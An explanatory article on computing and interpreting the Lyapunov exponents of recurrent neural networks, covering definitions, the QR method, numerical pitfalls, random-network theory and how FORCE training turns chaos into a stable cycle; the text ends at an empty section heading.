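# Lyapunov exponents of trained recurrent neural networks: what they show about stability, memory and chaos

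## What is a Lyapunov exponent of a recurrent network?

A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which a small change in a system's state grows or shrinks over time. If the exponent is positive, two nearly identical states soon lead to very different futures, as they do in the weather, whereas if it is negative, the difference between them shrinks.

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time, updating an internal state at each step from the previous state and the current input. Engineers use these networks for text, speech and sensor signals, and neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. Mathematically, a recurrent network is a dynamical system, so it has Lyapunov exponents, one for each dimension of its state, and anyone with the trained weights can compute them. They bear on whether the network is chaotic, how long a trace of an input lasts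 in it, and how well error signals travel back through it during training. How much we can conclude from them depends on exactly what they measure, and a one-sentence definition leaves out some of the conditions.

### A small change, step by step

In its simplest form a recurrent network follows the rule

h_t = φ(V h_{t−1} + U x_t + b).

Here h_t is the hidden state at step t, a vector of N numbers, one for each unit, and x_t is the input. The matrix V holds the recurrent weights, the matrix U holds the input weights, and b is a constant bias. The function φ acts on each unit separately. It is often tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The matrix W maps the hidden state to the network's output.

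Now nudge the old state h_{t−1} by a small vector u and leave the input alone. The new state shifts by J_t u, where J_t is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new hidden state with respect to the previous one:

J_t = diag(φ′(a_t)) V, with a_t = V h_{t−1} + U x_t + b.

V mixes the change among the units, and each unit then multiplies its share by the slope of φ at its current input. For tanh, that slope is 1 at zero and close to 0 when the unit is saturated, with its output near −1 or 1. The same weights can therefore amplify a change when the network is in one state and nearly erase it when the network is in another, so V alone does not determine the exponents.

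Over many steps the Jacobians multiply. A change u at the start becomes T_t u after t steps, where T_t = J_t J_{t−1} ⋯ J_1 is the Jacobian product. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, gives the geometric picture: a tiny ball of starting states turns into an ellipsoid, whose axes lengthen or shorten exponentially. The stretching factors along those axes are the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ σ_N of the product, and the Lyapunov exponents are their long-run logarithmic growth rates:

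λ_i = lim (1/t) ln σ_i(T_t), as t goes to infinity.

The N exponents in descending order make up the Lyapunov spectrum. Almost every small change has some component along the fastest-growing direction, so the largest exponent, λ1, eventually determines how fast it grows or shrinks. The other exponents give the rates for changes confined to slower directions. The standard numerical method relies on the fact that the sum of the first k exponents is the growth rate of a small k-dimensional volume. The rates are per step in a network like this one and per unit of time in continuous-time models.

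Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, point out that the limit of an infinitesimally small change must be taken before the limit of infinite time. The units of a tanh network are bounded, so a difference of fixed size between two states would eventually stop growing, and its long-run growth rate would be zero even in a chaotic network. The exponents therefore describe infinitesimal changes, and a separate argument is needed to show what they imply for a disturbance of finite size.

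If λ1 is negative, neighbouring states converge. A network without varying input then ends up at a fixed point or in a repeating cycle. Both are attractors, meaning sets of states towards which nearby states move. If λ1 is zero, a change along at least one direction neither grows nor decays exponentially. A continuous-time network without varying input always has such a direction if it keeps moving, because a small shift along its own path only changes its timing. If λ1 is positive and the activity stays bounded, the network is chaotic. The definition requires bounded activity because a linear unit that doubles its state at each step also has a positive exponent, but its state just grows without limit.

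The Jacobian product also appears in training. Backpropagation through time, the usual training method, computes how the error at a late step depends on the weights by tracing that dependence back through all the earlier steps. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues, 2020) gives the resulting gradient, which contains the transpose of the Jacobian product. The transpose has the same singular values as the product.

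The definition also applies to networks with more complex update rules, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), for many years the standard recurrent network. An LSTM has a second state vector alongside h_t, called the cell state. Three gates control it, each with a value between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. The forget gate multiplies the old cell state, the input gate scales what the network adds to it, and the output gate scales what passes from the cell into h_t. With N units, the full state has 2N numbers, so the network has 2N exponents. If a forget gate stays at 0.99 and a change in its cell does not also spread through the other weights, the change shrinks by 1% per step, a rate of about −0.01.

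### One unit by hand

The smallest useful example has one unit, no input and a recurrent weight of 2:

h_t = tanh(2 h_{t−1}).

The Jacobian is now a single number, 2(1 − h_t²), because the slope of tanh is 1 − h² where its value is h.

Three states reproduce themselves under this rule, namely 0 and roughly ±0.96. At 0 the Jacobian is 2. A small change doubles at every step and the exponent is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the state is unstable. At ±0.96 the Jacobian is about 0.17. A small change shrinks to a sixth of its size at every step, the exponent is about −1.8, and both states are stable. (A unit with two stable states can store one bit.)

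The value 0.69 belongs to a unit that sits at exactly 0, where the slightest push moves it away for good, and it does not make the unit chaotic. If the state starts at 0.001 instead, it roughly doubles at each step at first, then levels off and reaches 0.956 after thirteen steps. A tiny difference in the starting value grows about 370-fold over the first nine steps, then shrinks, and first becomes smaller than it was at the beginning at the fourteenth. After that it keeps shrinking sixfold per step, and the average rate over the whole run falls slowly towards −1.8, which is the exponent of this trajectory despite the early growth.

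### Autonomous, driven and closed-loop networks

One set of weights can have three different spectra, depending on how the network runs.

An autonomous network runs without varying input, so its next state depends only on its present one, while a driven network receives a sequence of external inputs. *Advantages of biologically-inspired adaptive neural activation in RNNs during learning* (2020) treats the two as dynamical systems that share one update rule, and reports exponents for trained networks with all inputs set to zero. Setting the inputs to zero is convenient, but few trained networks are used that way.

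Whether a trained network behaves chaotically can depend on whether it is receiving input. *A recurrent neural network without chaos* (2016) tested an LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. With the inputs set to zero, two copies whose starting states differed by at most one part in ten million per component stayed together at first, then diverged strongly and irregularly, as is typical of chaos. When the LSTM received text, the initial difference vanished.

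For a driven network, the Jacobian is the derivative with respect to the previous state, with the input held fixed. The exponents therefore describe how the gap changes between two copies of the network that start in slightly different states and receive the same inputs. They do not measure how far apart two different inputs would push the network, which also depends on U. Vogt and colleagues illustrate this by running a tanh network from ten random states under each of two random input sequences. When λ1 is negative, the activity settles into a path that depends on the input sequence but no longer on the starting state. When λ1 is positive, runs with the same inputs keep differing.

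Physicists call these the conditional Lyapunov exponents because they depend on the driving signal. Hart (2024), in *Attractor reconstruction with reservoir computers*, explains that if a system with D variables drives a network of N units, the two together have D + N exponents. D of these belong to the driving system, which the network does not affect, and the other N are the network's conditional exponents. A chaotic signal can therefore drive a network whose own exponents are all negative. The network's activity looks erratic, but the irregularity comes from the signal, and two copies of the network given the same signal would converge to the same activity.

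The inputs still influence the exponents, because they move the units to steeper or flatter parts of φ. A constant input of 3 leaves the one-unit network with a single stable state, deep in saturation, whose exponent is about −7.9. Inputs usually lower the exponents of random networks too. *A local Echo State Property through the largest Lyapunov exponent* (2014) describes the input as a bias that varies over time and lowers the average slope of the units. Engelken and colleagues found that λ1 fell steadily as they drove random networks with stronger noise, which they attribute partly to the noise reducing the correlation between successive Jacobians. But an input of 0.3 raises the exponent of the one-unit network's negative stable state from −1.8 to −1.0, because it moves that state from −0.96 to −0.91, where the slope is steeper. A driven network's exponents therefore depend on both its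 weights and the distribution of its inputs.

In a closed-loop network, the output at one step becomes the input at the next. *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?* (2020) studies one such case, a text generator that receives the word it has just produced. The system is formally autonomous again, since no varying input comes from outside, but a change can now also travel through the feedback. If the output is W h_t and goes straight back in, the Jacobian becomes diag(φ′)(V + UW), and the exponents generally differ from both those of the driven network and those of the same network with its inputs switched off.

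In a reservoir network, the recurrent and input weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights W, usually by a form of linear regression. Since W does not appear in the driven update, training cannot change the driven exponents. It does change the closed-loop exponents. Hart's reservoirs run in both modes, driven by data during training and fed their own predictions afterwards.

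### What Oseledets' theorem guarantees

The limit that defines a Lyapunov exponent need not exist. The multiplicative ergodic theorem, which Valery Oseledets proved in the 1960s, gives conditions under which it does. *What are Lyapunov exponents, and why are they interesting?* (Wilkinson, 2016) introduces the setting with a die: each roll picks one matrix from a fixed collection, and the matrices are multiplied in the order of the rolls. The product depends on the sequence of rolls, but its long-run growth rates are, with probability one, the same for every sequence.

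The general theorem applies to processes whose statistics do not change over time and whose matrices are not too large on average. Along almost every trajectory of such a process, every non-zero initial change has a definite long-run growth rate, and these rates take at most N different values. If the process is also ergodic, meaning that it cannot be split into separate parts that trajectories never move between, the values are the same for almost every trajectory.

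The condition on size always holds in a tanh network, because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1 and so the Jacobian never stretches a change by more than V does. *Exponential state estimation, entropy and Lyapunov exponents* (2016) states a version of the theorem that does not require the Jacobians to be invertible. This helps with units whose slope can be exactly zero, though some exponents may then be minus infinity.

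Stationarity is a more serious requirement. For a driven network, it means that the inputs come from a source with fixed statistics. Under this condition, the theory of random dynamical systems implies that different input sequences from the same source lead to the same exponents. Changing the source's statistics, such as its variance, can change the exponents. Many analytical results assume uncorrelated Gaussian inputs. Vogt and colleagues expect the framework to cover written text and motion-capture recordings too, which is reasonable but unproven.

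Ergodicity is the assumption that trained networks most easily violate. Clark assumes, as numerical studies commonly do, that the network has a single ergodic distribution of long-run states. The one-unit network has three, one at each fixed point. With the constant input of 0.3 again, the stable fixed point at −0.91 has an exponent of −1.0, and the other stable one, now at 0.98, has an exponent of −2.5. An average over random starting points would describe neither. Networks driven by an input sequence can also have several stable responses. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) defines a count of a network's stable responses to a single input sequence, and gives a context-dependent task that requires a network to learn two. When a network has several attractors, any report of its exponents has to state which attractor they belong to.

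The theorem also gives no rate of convergence to the limit. Any actual computation stops after a finite number of steps, so it returns finite-time exponents, which are the growth rates over those steps. *Full Lyapunov Spectra of Random Neural Networks, Part I* (Wang and Dai, 2026) treats these exponents with a separate theory from the one for the long-run values.

### Attractor dimension and entropy rate

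A spectrum of several hundred numbers calls for summaries, and two are standard besides λ1.

The Kaplan–Yorke dimension estimates how many dimensions the attractor fills. Add the exponents from the largest downwards. As long as the running sum is positive, small volumes of that many dimensions grow, and once it is negative they shrink. The dimension is the point where growth and shrinkage balance. If j is the largest number of exponents whose sum is still at least zero, then

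D = j + (λ_1 + … + λ_j) / |λ_{j+1}|.

A hypothetical four-unit network with exponents 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.5 has running sums of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3, so j is 3 and D = 3 + 0.2/0.5 = 3.4. A network at a stable fixed point has dimension 0. James Kaplan and James Yorke conjectured that D equals the information dimension, a measure of how the attractor fills space at ever finer resolution, but mathematicians have proved this only in special cases. D has an advantage over a count of principal components, the more familiar measure in neuroscience, because a smooth change of coordinates doesn't alter it.

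The entropy rate, also called the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, is the sum of the positive exponents, 0.3 in the same example. Two starting states may be too close together to distinguish with an instrument of limited precision. In a chaotic network, their difference grows until it is measurable, so later measurements give information about the starting state that the first could not. The entropy rate is the rate at which this information becomes available, in nats per step (one bit is 0.69 nats).

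The sum is an upper bound on this entropy, by Ruelle's inequality. The bound can be loose. The one-unit network sitting at exactly 0 has a positive exponent of 0.69, yet its state never changes, so its entropy is zero. The sum equals the entropy exactly when the long-run distribution of states is an SRB measure, which roughly means that it is spread smoothly along the directions in which changes grow. François Ledrappier and Lai-Sang Young proved this, and *Classification of Higher Rank Codimension One Actions* (2026) restates their theorem. For networks driven by random noise, Engelken and colleagues cite a related theorem that guarantees an SRB measure whenever λ1 is positive. There is no such general guarantee for a trained network running autonomously or in a closed loop, so it is safer to treat the sum as an upper bound there.

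In the standard model of a random recurrent network, which Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers introduced in 1988, the recurrent weights are random with standard deviation g/√N, where g is the coupling strength and N is the number of units. In very large networks, activity dies out when g is below 1 and is chaotic when g is above 1. Small networks are less predictable. Engelken and colleagues found a median threshold of about 4 for networks of 50 units, and many small networks showed no chaos at all. In continuous-time networks of 1,000 units, the attractor dimension stayed below a tenth of N, however strong the coupling. The Lyapunov spectrum for those networks came from simulation. In October 2026, Clark derived the full spectrum for very large networks, and Wang and Dai reached overlapping results the same month.

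The entropy rate and the attractor dimension do not always rise and fall with λ1. In the discrete-time version of the model, λ1 keeps rising with g, but fewer and fewer exponents are positive, so the entropy rate peaks and then falls. When Engelken and colleagues raised the forget-gate bias in random LSTMs without input, λ1 and the entropy rate fell but the attractor dimension rose, because more exponents were close to zero and so more of them had to be added before the running sum became negative.

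## How are the exponents of a trained network computed, and how accurate are they?

Computing the exponents directly from their definition fails within a few dozen steps. This method runs the trained network, multiplies its Jacobians together and takes the singular values of the product. If the exponents range from 0 down to −2 per step, then after 18 steps the product stretches its strongest direction about 4 × 10¹⁵ times as much as its weakest. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so by then rounding error in the strongest direction has obscured the weakest, and no later processing can recover the lost exponents. Single precision, which is common in training, keeps about 7 digits and has the same problem after 8 steps.

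### The QR method

The standard solution, which Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published in 1980, avoids computing the long product. It follows a set of perpendicular vectors along the trajectory and makes them perpendicular again before they all line up with the fastest-growing direction.

1. Run the network on typical inputs until its state has settled onto an attractor, and discard this part.
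2. Choose k perpendicular vectors of length 1 and make them the columns of a matrix Q. For the full spectrum, k equals N, the number of state variables.
3. Advance the network by one step, compute the Jacobian J_t and multiply to get J_t Q. The columns now have different lengths and are no longer perpendicular.
4. Factorise the result as J_t Q = Q′R. The columns of Q′ are again perpendicular with length 1, and R is upper triangular (zero below the diagonal) with a positive diagonal. This is the QR decomposition.
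5. Add the logarithm of each diagonal entry R_ii to a running total for that i, replace Q with Q′ and return to step 3.
6. At the end, divide each total by the number of steps.

The case of two vectors shows why the diagonal of R is recorded. The Jacobian turns the unit square they span into a parallelogram with base R_11 and height R_22. The entry above the diagonal gives the slant, which does not affect the area. The average of ln R_11 is therefore the growth rate of lengths, λ1. The average of ln R_11 + ln R_22 is the growth rate of areas, λ1 + λ2, so ln R_22 averages to λ2. The same argument with volumes gives the rest of the spectrum.

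The factorisation changes only the length of the first vector, so that vector can turn towards the fastest-growing direction. It removes from each later vector any component along the earlier ones. Engelken and colleagues note that, under general conditions, almost any starting set of vectors converges exponentially to the same directions.

### A quarter turn at every step

Suppose a two-unit system has the same Jacobian, J = SA, at every step. The matrix A = diag(2, 1/2) doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and S then rotates the plane by a quarter turn, so J sends (x, y) to (−y/2, 2x). Applying J again gives (−x, −y), so J² = −I. Each step doubles the length of vectors along the first axis, but every vector returns to its original length after two steps, so both exponents are zero.

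If Q starts as the identity, the QR method records the following:

| Step | R_11 | R_22 | Running average of ln R_11 | Running average of ln R_22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.23 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The rotation carries the vector that has just doubled into the direction that A halves. After an odd number of steps t, the averages are ±0.69/t, and they tend to zero as t grows.

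The singular values of J are 2 and 1/2, so averaging their logarithms would give exponents of ±0.69. The eigenvalues of J are ±i, both of size 1, so the logarithms of their sizes give exponents of 0. This is correct, but only because the Jacobian never changes. If J instead alternates with J′ = AS, which has the same eigenvalues and singular values, then J′J = −A² stretches one direction fourfold every two steps, and the exponents are ±0.69. No statistic of the single-step eigenvalues or singular values can distinguish the two cases, because the exponents depend on whether each step stretches the same direction as the step before it.

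Wang and Dai showed the same thing in random networks of 4,096 units. They generated a history of slopes for every unit, then replayed it three times as fast, with the units' leak unchanged. The Jacobians at any single moment had the same statistics at both speeds, and the average of all the exponents was also the same, but the mean number of positive exponents fell from 10.0 to 2.5.

### Warm-up and length of run

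The averages mean little until the state has reached the attractor and the vectors have turned towards their long-run directions. The basic algorithm of Vogt and colleagues starts with the hidden state at zero and Q as the identity, and it averages from the first step, without allowing time for either change.

The one-unit network h_t = tanh(2 h_{t−1}), again started at 0.001, has an exponent of −1.79. Averaging over the first 100 steps, which include the early growth, gives −1.54, and averaging over the first 1,000 gives −1.77. If we discard the first 20 steps, the next 100 give −1.79. A transient adds a roughly fixed amount to the total, so its effect on the average shrinks only in inverse proportion to the length of the run.

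Averaging over several inputs doesn't reduce the error from the transient, because runs from the same starting point share the same transient. Ten 100-step runs of the one-unit network would still average −1.54. Vogt and colleagues ran their trained LSTMs for 100 steps on each of 10 test sequences and reported the mean of the ten spectra. This is fast because the runs can go in parallel. In the published version of their paper, they say that the approach assumes ergodicity and short transients, and they leave the effect of the number of sequences on precision to future work.

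They also see a sign of convergence in the running averages, which are barely changing by step 100. This is weak evidence, since a running average has to flatten as it covers more steps. At step 100 of the one-unit run, the average changes by only 0.0025 per step but is still 0.25 from the true value. Comparing averages over separate, later stretches of the run is a better check. In their appendix, they do test a warm-up of 100 or 250 steps, which removes most of the large early changes.

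Estimating an exponent from 100 steps on each of 10 sequences can leave an error of about 0.01, which matters when the exponent is close to zero. An early transient that stretches changes in the hidden state by a factor of 2.7 shifts the estimate by 0.01. Sampling noise can add an error of similar size. If ln R_11 has a standard deviation of 0.3 across steps and successive values are independent, the standard error over 1,000 steps is about 0.01. Successive steps on real text are probably correlated, which would make the standard error larger. The vectors also align slowly when exponents are close together. If λ1 and λ2 differ by 0.01, the first vector still has 37% of its initial misalignment after 100 steps.

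So these settings can probably separate exponents that differ by tenths, but not by hundredths. That is enough for some of the comparisons Vogt and colleagues make, such as whether λ1 has risen past −0.5 during training, beyond which they saw little further effect on performance. It is not enough to tell whether a network with λ1 near zero is slightly stable or slightly chaotic. (For a network that only ever reads 100 characters at a time, the growth rate over 100 steps may be the more useful number anyway, but it is a finite-time exponent.)

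Clark used much more cautious settings for random networks. He discarded at least 300 time units, let the vectors align for another 200, and then averaged over 2,000 to 8,000. A time unit is the time constant of a single network unit, or one step in the discrete-time version.

Two studies could also report different finite-time exponents for the same network, though neither calculation is wrong, because the QR averages and the rates from the singular values of the Jacobian product agree only in the limit of an infinitely long run. For example, a shear that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) at every step has two exponents of zero. QR started from the identity gives exactly zero for any run length, but the singular values of the 100-step product give rates of ±0.046.

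### The gap between QR steps, and rounding

The factorisation takes the most computation of any part of the calculation, and Vogt and colleagues point out that performing it only every few steps speeds up the calculation almost in proportion to the gap between factorisations. During each gap, however, the vectors turn towards one another, and the original rounding problem returns on a smaller scale. The most negative exponents are affected first, and the lower end of the spectrum flattens into a false plateau. In one of their trained networks, the upper half of the spectrum was nearly identical for every gap they tried, while the lower half clearly changed.

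Engelken and colleagues give a rule for choosing the gap between QR steps, based on the largest tolerable ratio between the longest and shortest stretch. The gap is the logarithm of that ratio divided by λ1 − λ_k, where λ_k is the smallest exponent wanted. With exponents from 0 to −2 and a tolerable ratio of 10⁸, the gap can be about 9 time steps. Because the rule requires the exponents in advance, they suggest estimating them roughly in a short run with frequent QR steps before doing the long run.

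Some rounding errors remain even with frequent QR steps. In single precision, tanh(9.1) rounds to exactly 1. A program that computes the slope as 1 − h² then gets zero, although the true slope is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. A few saturated units can turn a very negative exponent into minus infinity. The largest exponents rarely depend on such units. Engelken and colleagues found no systematic change when they repeated some calculations on random networks with arbitrary-precision arithmetic.

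### Starting states and several attractors

Each run gives the exponents of only one attractor. Engelken and colleagues report that trained firing-rate networks often have more than one, so it is worth repeating the calculation from many starting states and looking at each result separately before averaging.

Starting every run at zero is particularly risky when the network has no input. The one-unit network then stays at its unstable state, and the method returns 0.69 with no warning. The LSTMs that Vogt and colleagues trained on *War and Peace* had no bias terms, so without input they would also stay at zero if both state vectors started there. In the experiments, the text input moves the state away from zero at once.

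### Which variables make up the state of an LSTM?

The state of an LSTM includes both the hidden state h and the cell state c, so a full calculation uses a 2N × 2N Jacobian. Engelken and colleagues used this Jacobian for random LSTMs. Vogt and colleagues used only the hidden state and obtained N exponents. The formulas in their appendix differentiate h_t with respect to h_{t−1} while holding the previous cell state fixed.

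Using the hidden-state Jacobian instead of the full-state Jacobian can change the answer completely. In a one-unit LSTM whose gates depend only on the input and whose forget gate stays at 0.99, the full state has one exponent of about −0.01, the decay rate of the cell, and another of minus infinity, because nothing depends on the old h. The hidden-state Jacobian is zero at every step, so its only exponent is minus infinity. It misses the slow memory because it leaves out the direct path from the old cell state to the new one, which is the reason for using an LSTM.

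Trained LSTMs have recurrent connections to their gates, so the gap will usually be less extreme. Still, a product of these partial Jacobians does not describe how an actual change of state develops, and its growth rates are not the Lyapunov exponents of the LSTM as a dynamical system. Vogt and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller treatment would add another N exponents. The values they computed may still be useful for comparing LSTMs with one another, but not for comparing an LSTM with another kind of network. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler gated design, does not have this problem because it carries only h. In a network with several layers, the state includes every layer's vectors.

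### The time step in continuous-time models

Neuroscientists often train networks that approximate a differential equation. If a unit's time constant is 1, each step of length Δt keeps a fraction 1 − Δt of the old state and adds Δt times the recurrent input. To get rates that are comparable across step lengths, one then has to divide the logarithms by elapsed time, not by the number of steps.

But the step length also changes the dynamics. In the published version of their paper, Engelken and colleagues varied the step length Δt in random networks with strong coupling (g = 10). The average of all the exponents followed ln(1 − Δt)/Δt, which approaches −1 for very small steps and is −1.05 at Δt = 0.1 and −1.39 at Δt = 0.5. The largest exponent changed only moderately, but the number of positive exponents rose, and the entropy rate and attractor dimension rose strongly with it.

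The correct time step depends on the question. If someone trained and used a network with Δt = 0.5, the right exponents are the ones computed at that step, because they describe the discrete network that was trained. A claim about the underlying differential equation, or about a brain circuit that it represents, must still hold when the exponents are recomputed with a smaller step.

### Checks on the result

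Engelken and colleagues ran eight checks on their spectra. Comparing networks of different sizes and comparing λ1 with theory both rely on the weights being random. The other six checks also work for a trained network. Five of them repeat the calculation with a longer run, a shorter gap between QR steps, a shorter time step (if the model is continuous), a different initial Q, or higher precision. The sixth tests whether the exponent that should be zero is close to zero.

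The last of these is especially useful near the edge of chaos. A continuous-time network whose state keeps changing under constant input has one exponent of exactly zero, so the computed value of that exponent measures the error near zero. Networks with varying input have no such reference value.

Another check is that the sum of all N exponents must equal the average of ln |det J_t|. A mismatch can reveal rounding errors caused by too long a gap between QR steps, but the check can't detect an inadequate warm-up, because both quantities would include the same transient.

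### Following two nearby trajectories

A cruder method, which needs no Jacobian, is to run two copies of the network on the same inputs from slightly different states and measure how fast the distance between them grows or shrinks. With an initial distance of 10⁻⁸ and a λ1 of 0.1, the copies are about as far apart as the attractor allows after some 180 steps, and continuing the run past that point lowers the estimate towards zero. In a strongly stable network, the distance shrinks until it is lost in rounding error, which takes about 10 steps if λ1 is −1.8.

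The usual fix is to reset the second copy every few steps. At each reset, one records the logarithm of the factor by which the distance has changed, then moves the second copy back to the original distance along the line joining the two. The average of these logarithms per time step approximates λ1. If the original distance is too large, the estimate no longer describes infinitesimal changes, and if it is too small, rounding error dominates. In single precision, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a difference of 10⁻⁸ may be rounded to zero.

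Engelken and colleagues computed λ1 for random networks over a range of coupling strengths, using both Jacobians and two copies of the network, and the results agreed. The two-copy method is therefore a good independent test of a Jacobian derived by hand, and it is sometimes the only option for a network whose code cannot be differentiated. However, it gives only the largest exponent. Computing more requires several extra copies and repeated re-orthogonalisation, which amounts to the QR method with approximate Jacobians.

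### Cost, and faster methods

For Vogt and colleagues, computing a spectrum took about 4% as long as training. Their character-predicting LSTMs had 512 units and reached their lowest validation loss after an average of 26 epochs (passes through the training data), and computing the spectrum took about as long as one epoch. This estimate is for a 100-step run that uses an explicit formula for the Jacobian. With the same method, 10,000 steps would take about four times as long as training.

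Computing all N exponents requires N vectors and on the order of N³ operations per step, but computing only the largest k requires k vectors, which reduces the multiplication to about N²k operations. Clark usually computed the largest 256 to 1,024 exponents of his 4,096-unit networks, which was enough for the entropy rate and the attractor dimension. Even a few exponents can take a long time to compute for many networks. In *Harnessing omnipresent oscillator networks as computational resource* (2025), mapping the three largest exponents of a reservoir network across a range of parameters took about a week on one processor, and convergence required runs 5 to 12 times as long as the training data.

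The QR method is also hard to run in parallel, because each factorisation needs the result of the one before. Matrix products are easier to parallelise, since one can multiply neighbouring pairs of Jacobians simultaneously, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. A parallel scan uses this idea. As *PaPi* (2026) explains, it reduces the number of successive rounds from T to roughly log T, though it takes more operations in total. For 100,000 steps, that is about 17 rounds. However, the scan brings back the long products that QR was meant to avoid.

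Heinsen and Kozachkov (2025), in *Generalized Orders of Magnitude for Scalable, Parallel, High-Dynamic-Range Computation*, describe a way to compute the exponents in parallel. They store the logarithm and sign of each number, so that very large and very small products remain representable. The vectors would still collapse onto one direction, so their scan replaces vectors that have become nearly parallel with perpendicular ones spanning the same space. All the QR decompositions can then run at once. On systems from fields such as astrophysics, climatology and biochemistry, a single graphics processor produced accurate spectra orders of magnitude faster than the sequential method. The advantage began to level off at around 100,000 steps, when the QR decompositions saturated the processor.

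They did not test the method on the spectra of trained recurrent networks, where the gain could be smaller. The scan multiplies whole Jacobians together even when only λ1 is needed, whereas the sequential method can update a single vector. Memory is also an obstacle, because 10,000 Jacobians of a 512-unit network take up about 21 gigabytes in the number format they used.

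## What does training do to the exponents?

Before training, a recurrent network usually has random weights, so the network of Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers is the natural baseline. In continuous time, its state follows

τ dh/dt = −h + V φ(h),

where τ is the time constant of each unit, φ is tanh, and V holds the random weights, whose scale is the coupling strength g. The rates below are per τ, except where they are per second.

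### The random network

When the network is silent, every tanh has slope 1, and small changes follow the matrix −I + V. For large N, the eigenvalues of V evenly fill a disk of radius g, so the largest exponent is g − 1. At g = 0.8 it is −0.2, and any activity dies out. When g exceeds 1, weak activity grows until tanh begins to saturate, which lowers the slopes and slows the growth. The network ends up in chaotic activity that is much less unstable than the silent state. At g = 1.2, the largest exponent is 0.2 for the silent state and about 0.01 for the chaotic activity.

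Just above the transition, mean-field theory, which replaces the input from all the other units with a random signal of matching statistics, gives λ1 ≈ (g − 1)²/2. This is only the leading term, and it is soon too high as g increases. It gives 0.02 at g = 1.2 and 0.125 at g = 1.5, whereas Wang and Dai computed 0.012 and 0.047. At their value for g = 1.5, if τ is 10 milliseconds, a small difference between two network states takes about 0.2 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7. Several of the experiments below start from g = 1.5, so the chaos that training has to remove is fairly slow.

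Engelken and colleagues computed the rest of the spectrum numerically. When they plotted the exponents against rank divided by the number of units, N, the curves for networks of 200, 500 and 10,000 units coincided. The number of positive exponents, the entropy rate and the attractor dimension are therefore all proportional to N, although in continuous time the dimension stays below about a tenth of N. At any moment, the fastest-growing direction involves the equivalent of about a third of the units, and the units that dominate it change over time, so training can't remove the chaos by silencing a few unstable units.

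In continuous time, the average of all N exponents is −1 at any coupling strength. The leak (the −h term) contributes −1 for each unit, and the recurrent weights contribute nothing to the average because no unit connects to itself. Unless training creates strong self-connections, the average stays close to −1, so if training lowers some exponents, others must rise.

The spectrum of a large random network is also nearly symmetric about −1, so an exponent of 0.1 is paired with one near −2.1. This is because, apart from the leak, reversing time has the same effect as changing the sign of every weight, and a random matrix is as likely to be −V as V. Trained weights lack this symmetry, so flipping their signs can produce very different dynamics. Engelken and colleagues note that the argument for a symmetric spectrum generally fails after training.

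### Deriving the whole spectrum

In 1988, Sompolinsky and his co-authors named the full distribution of exponents as an open problem. Clark solved it with two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra worked alone for 100 minutes and produced a derivation whose results matched simulations. Clark then worked with both models to find a clearer version.

His method counts the exponents below a threshold s. Multiplying every Jacobian by the same suitable factor lowers all the exponents by s, so the directions whose exponents were below s now decay. Suppose a single push disturbs the linearised dynamics at one moment. Many histories of small changes are consistent with this push, since nothing fixes what came before it, but only one fades away in both the distant past and the distant future. In that history, the decaying part of the push is carried forwards in time, and the growing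 part, with its sign reversed, is carried backwards. Immediately after the push, the change consists only of the decaying part, so the matrix that turns the push into this change is a projection onto the decaying directions. The sum of its diagonal entries is the number of exponents below s.

The argument so far doesn't assume random weights, so it also holds for a trained network if the Jacobians are invertible. The next step does rely on randomness. Clark adds one unit to a large network and works out how its influence on the other units returns to it, which reduces the problem to equations for a single typical unit. The derivation assumes, without proof, that the limits of infinite network size and vanishing regularisation can be taken in either order. The predicted spectra agree closely with simulations of 4,096 units.

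Clark expects the method to extend to random weights with an added low-rank part (a matrix built from only a few patterns). One of the most common ways to train a chaotic network produces weights of almost this form, except that the learned part depends on the random part.

### From chaos to a cycle

FORCE, a training method that David Sussillo and Larry Abbott introduced in 2009, leaves the random recurrent weights V unchanged. The output is a readout z = w·φ(h), which feeds back to all the units through a fixed random vector f. The effective recurrent matrix is therefore V + f wᵀ, and training changes only w.

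*Comparison of FORCE trained spiking and rate neural networks* (Newton and Nicola, 2025) describes the network before, during and after learning. At first w is zero, and the network is chaotic. During learning, the recursive least squares algorithm corrects w so quickly that the output soon matches the target. The feedback is then nearly identical to the target signal, and it makes the units' activity regular, much as a strong input can suppress chaos. Training has succeeded if the network keeps producing the target after the corrections stop.

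Engelken and colleagues used FORCE to train a network of 200 units, with g = 1.5, to output a sine wave. Before training, the network's state moved on a chaotic attractor. Afterwards it followed a closed loop, with λ1 = 0 and all the other exponents negative, so the entropy rate was zero and the attractor dimension was 1. The individual units' waveforms varied in shape, and the readout combined them into a sine wave.

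One exponent is exactly zero for any such cycle in continuous time. If the network follows dh/dt = F(h), a small change δ in h follows dδ/dt = DF(h) δ, where DF is the matrix of derivatives of F. Differentiating the first equation with respect to time shows that the velocity dh/dt obeys the same equation as δ. The velocity returns to its starting value after each full cycle, so a small change along the direction of motion neither grows nor shrinks in the long run. Such a change shifts the network's timing, and the shift persists because a network without input has no time reference to correct it.

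A discrete-time network can have a cycle without a zero exponent. The one-unit network h_t = tanh(−2 h_{t−1}) settles into a cycle between about 0.96 and −0.96. Its exponent is −1.8 rather than zero because the cycle has no intermediate states to which a small change could move the network.

The sine-wave network's zero exponent therefore does not mean that it is at the edge of chaos. λ1 is zero whether the network returns to its cycle slowly or quickly after a small disturbance. λ2 gives the slowest rate of return, so it measures how firmly training has stabilised the cycle.

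### Three training methods on one task

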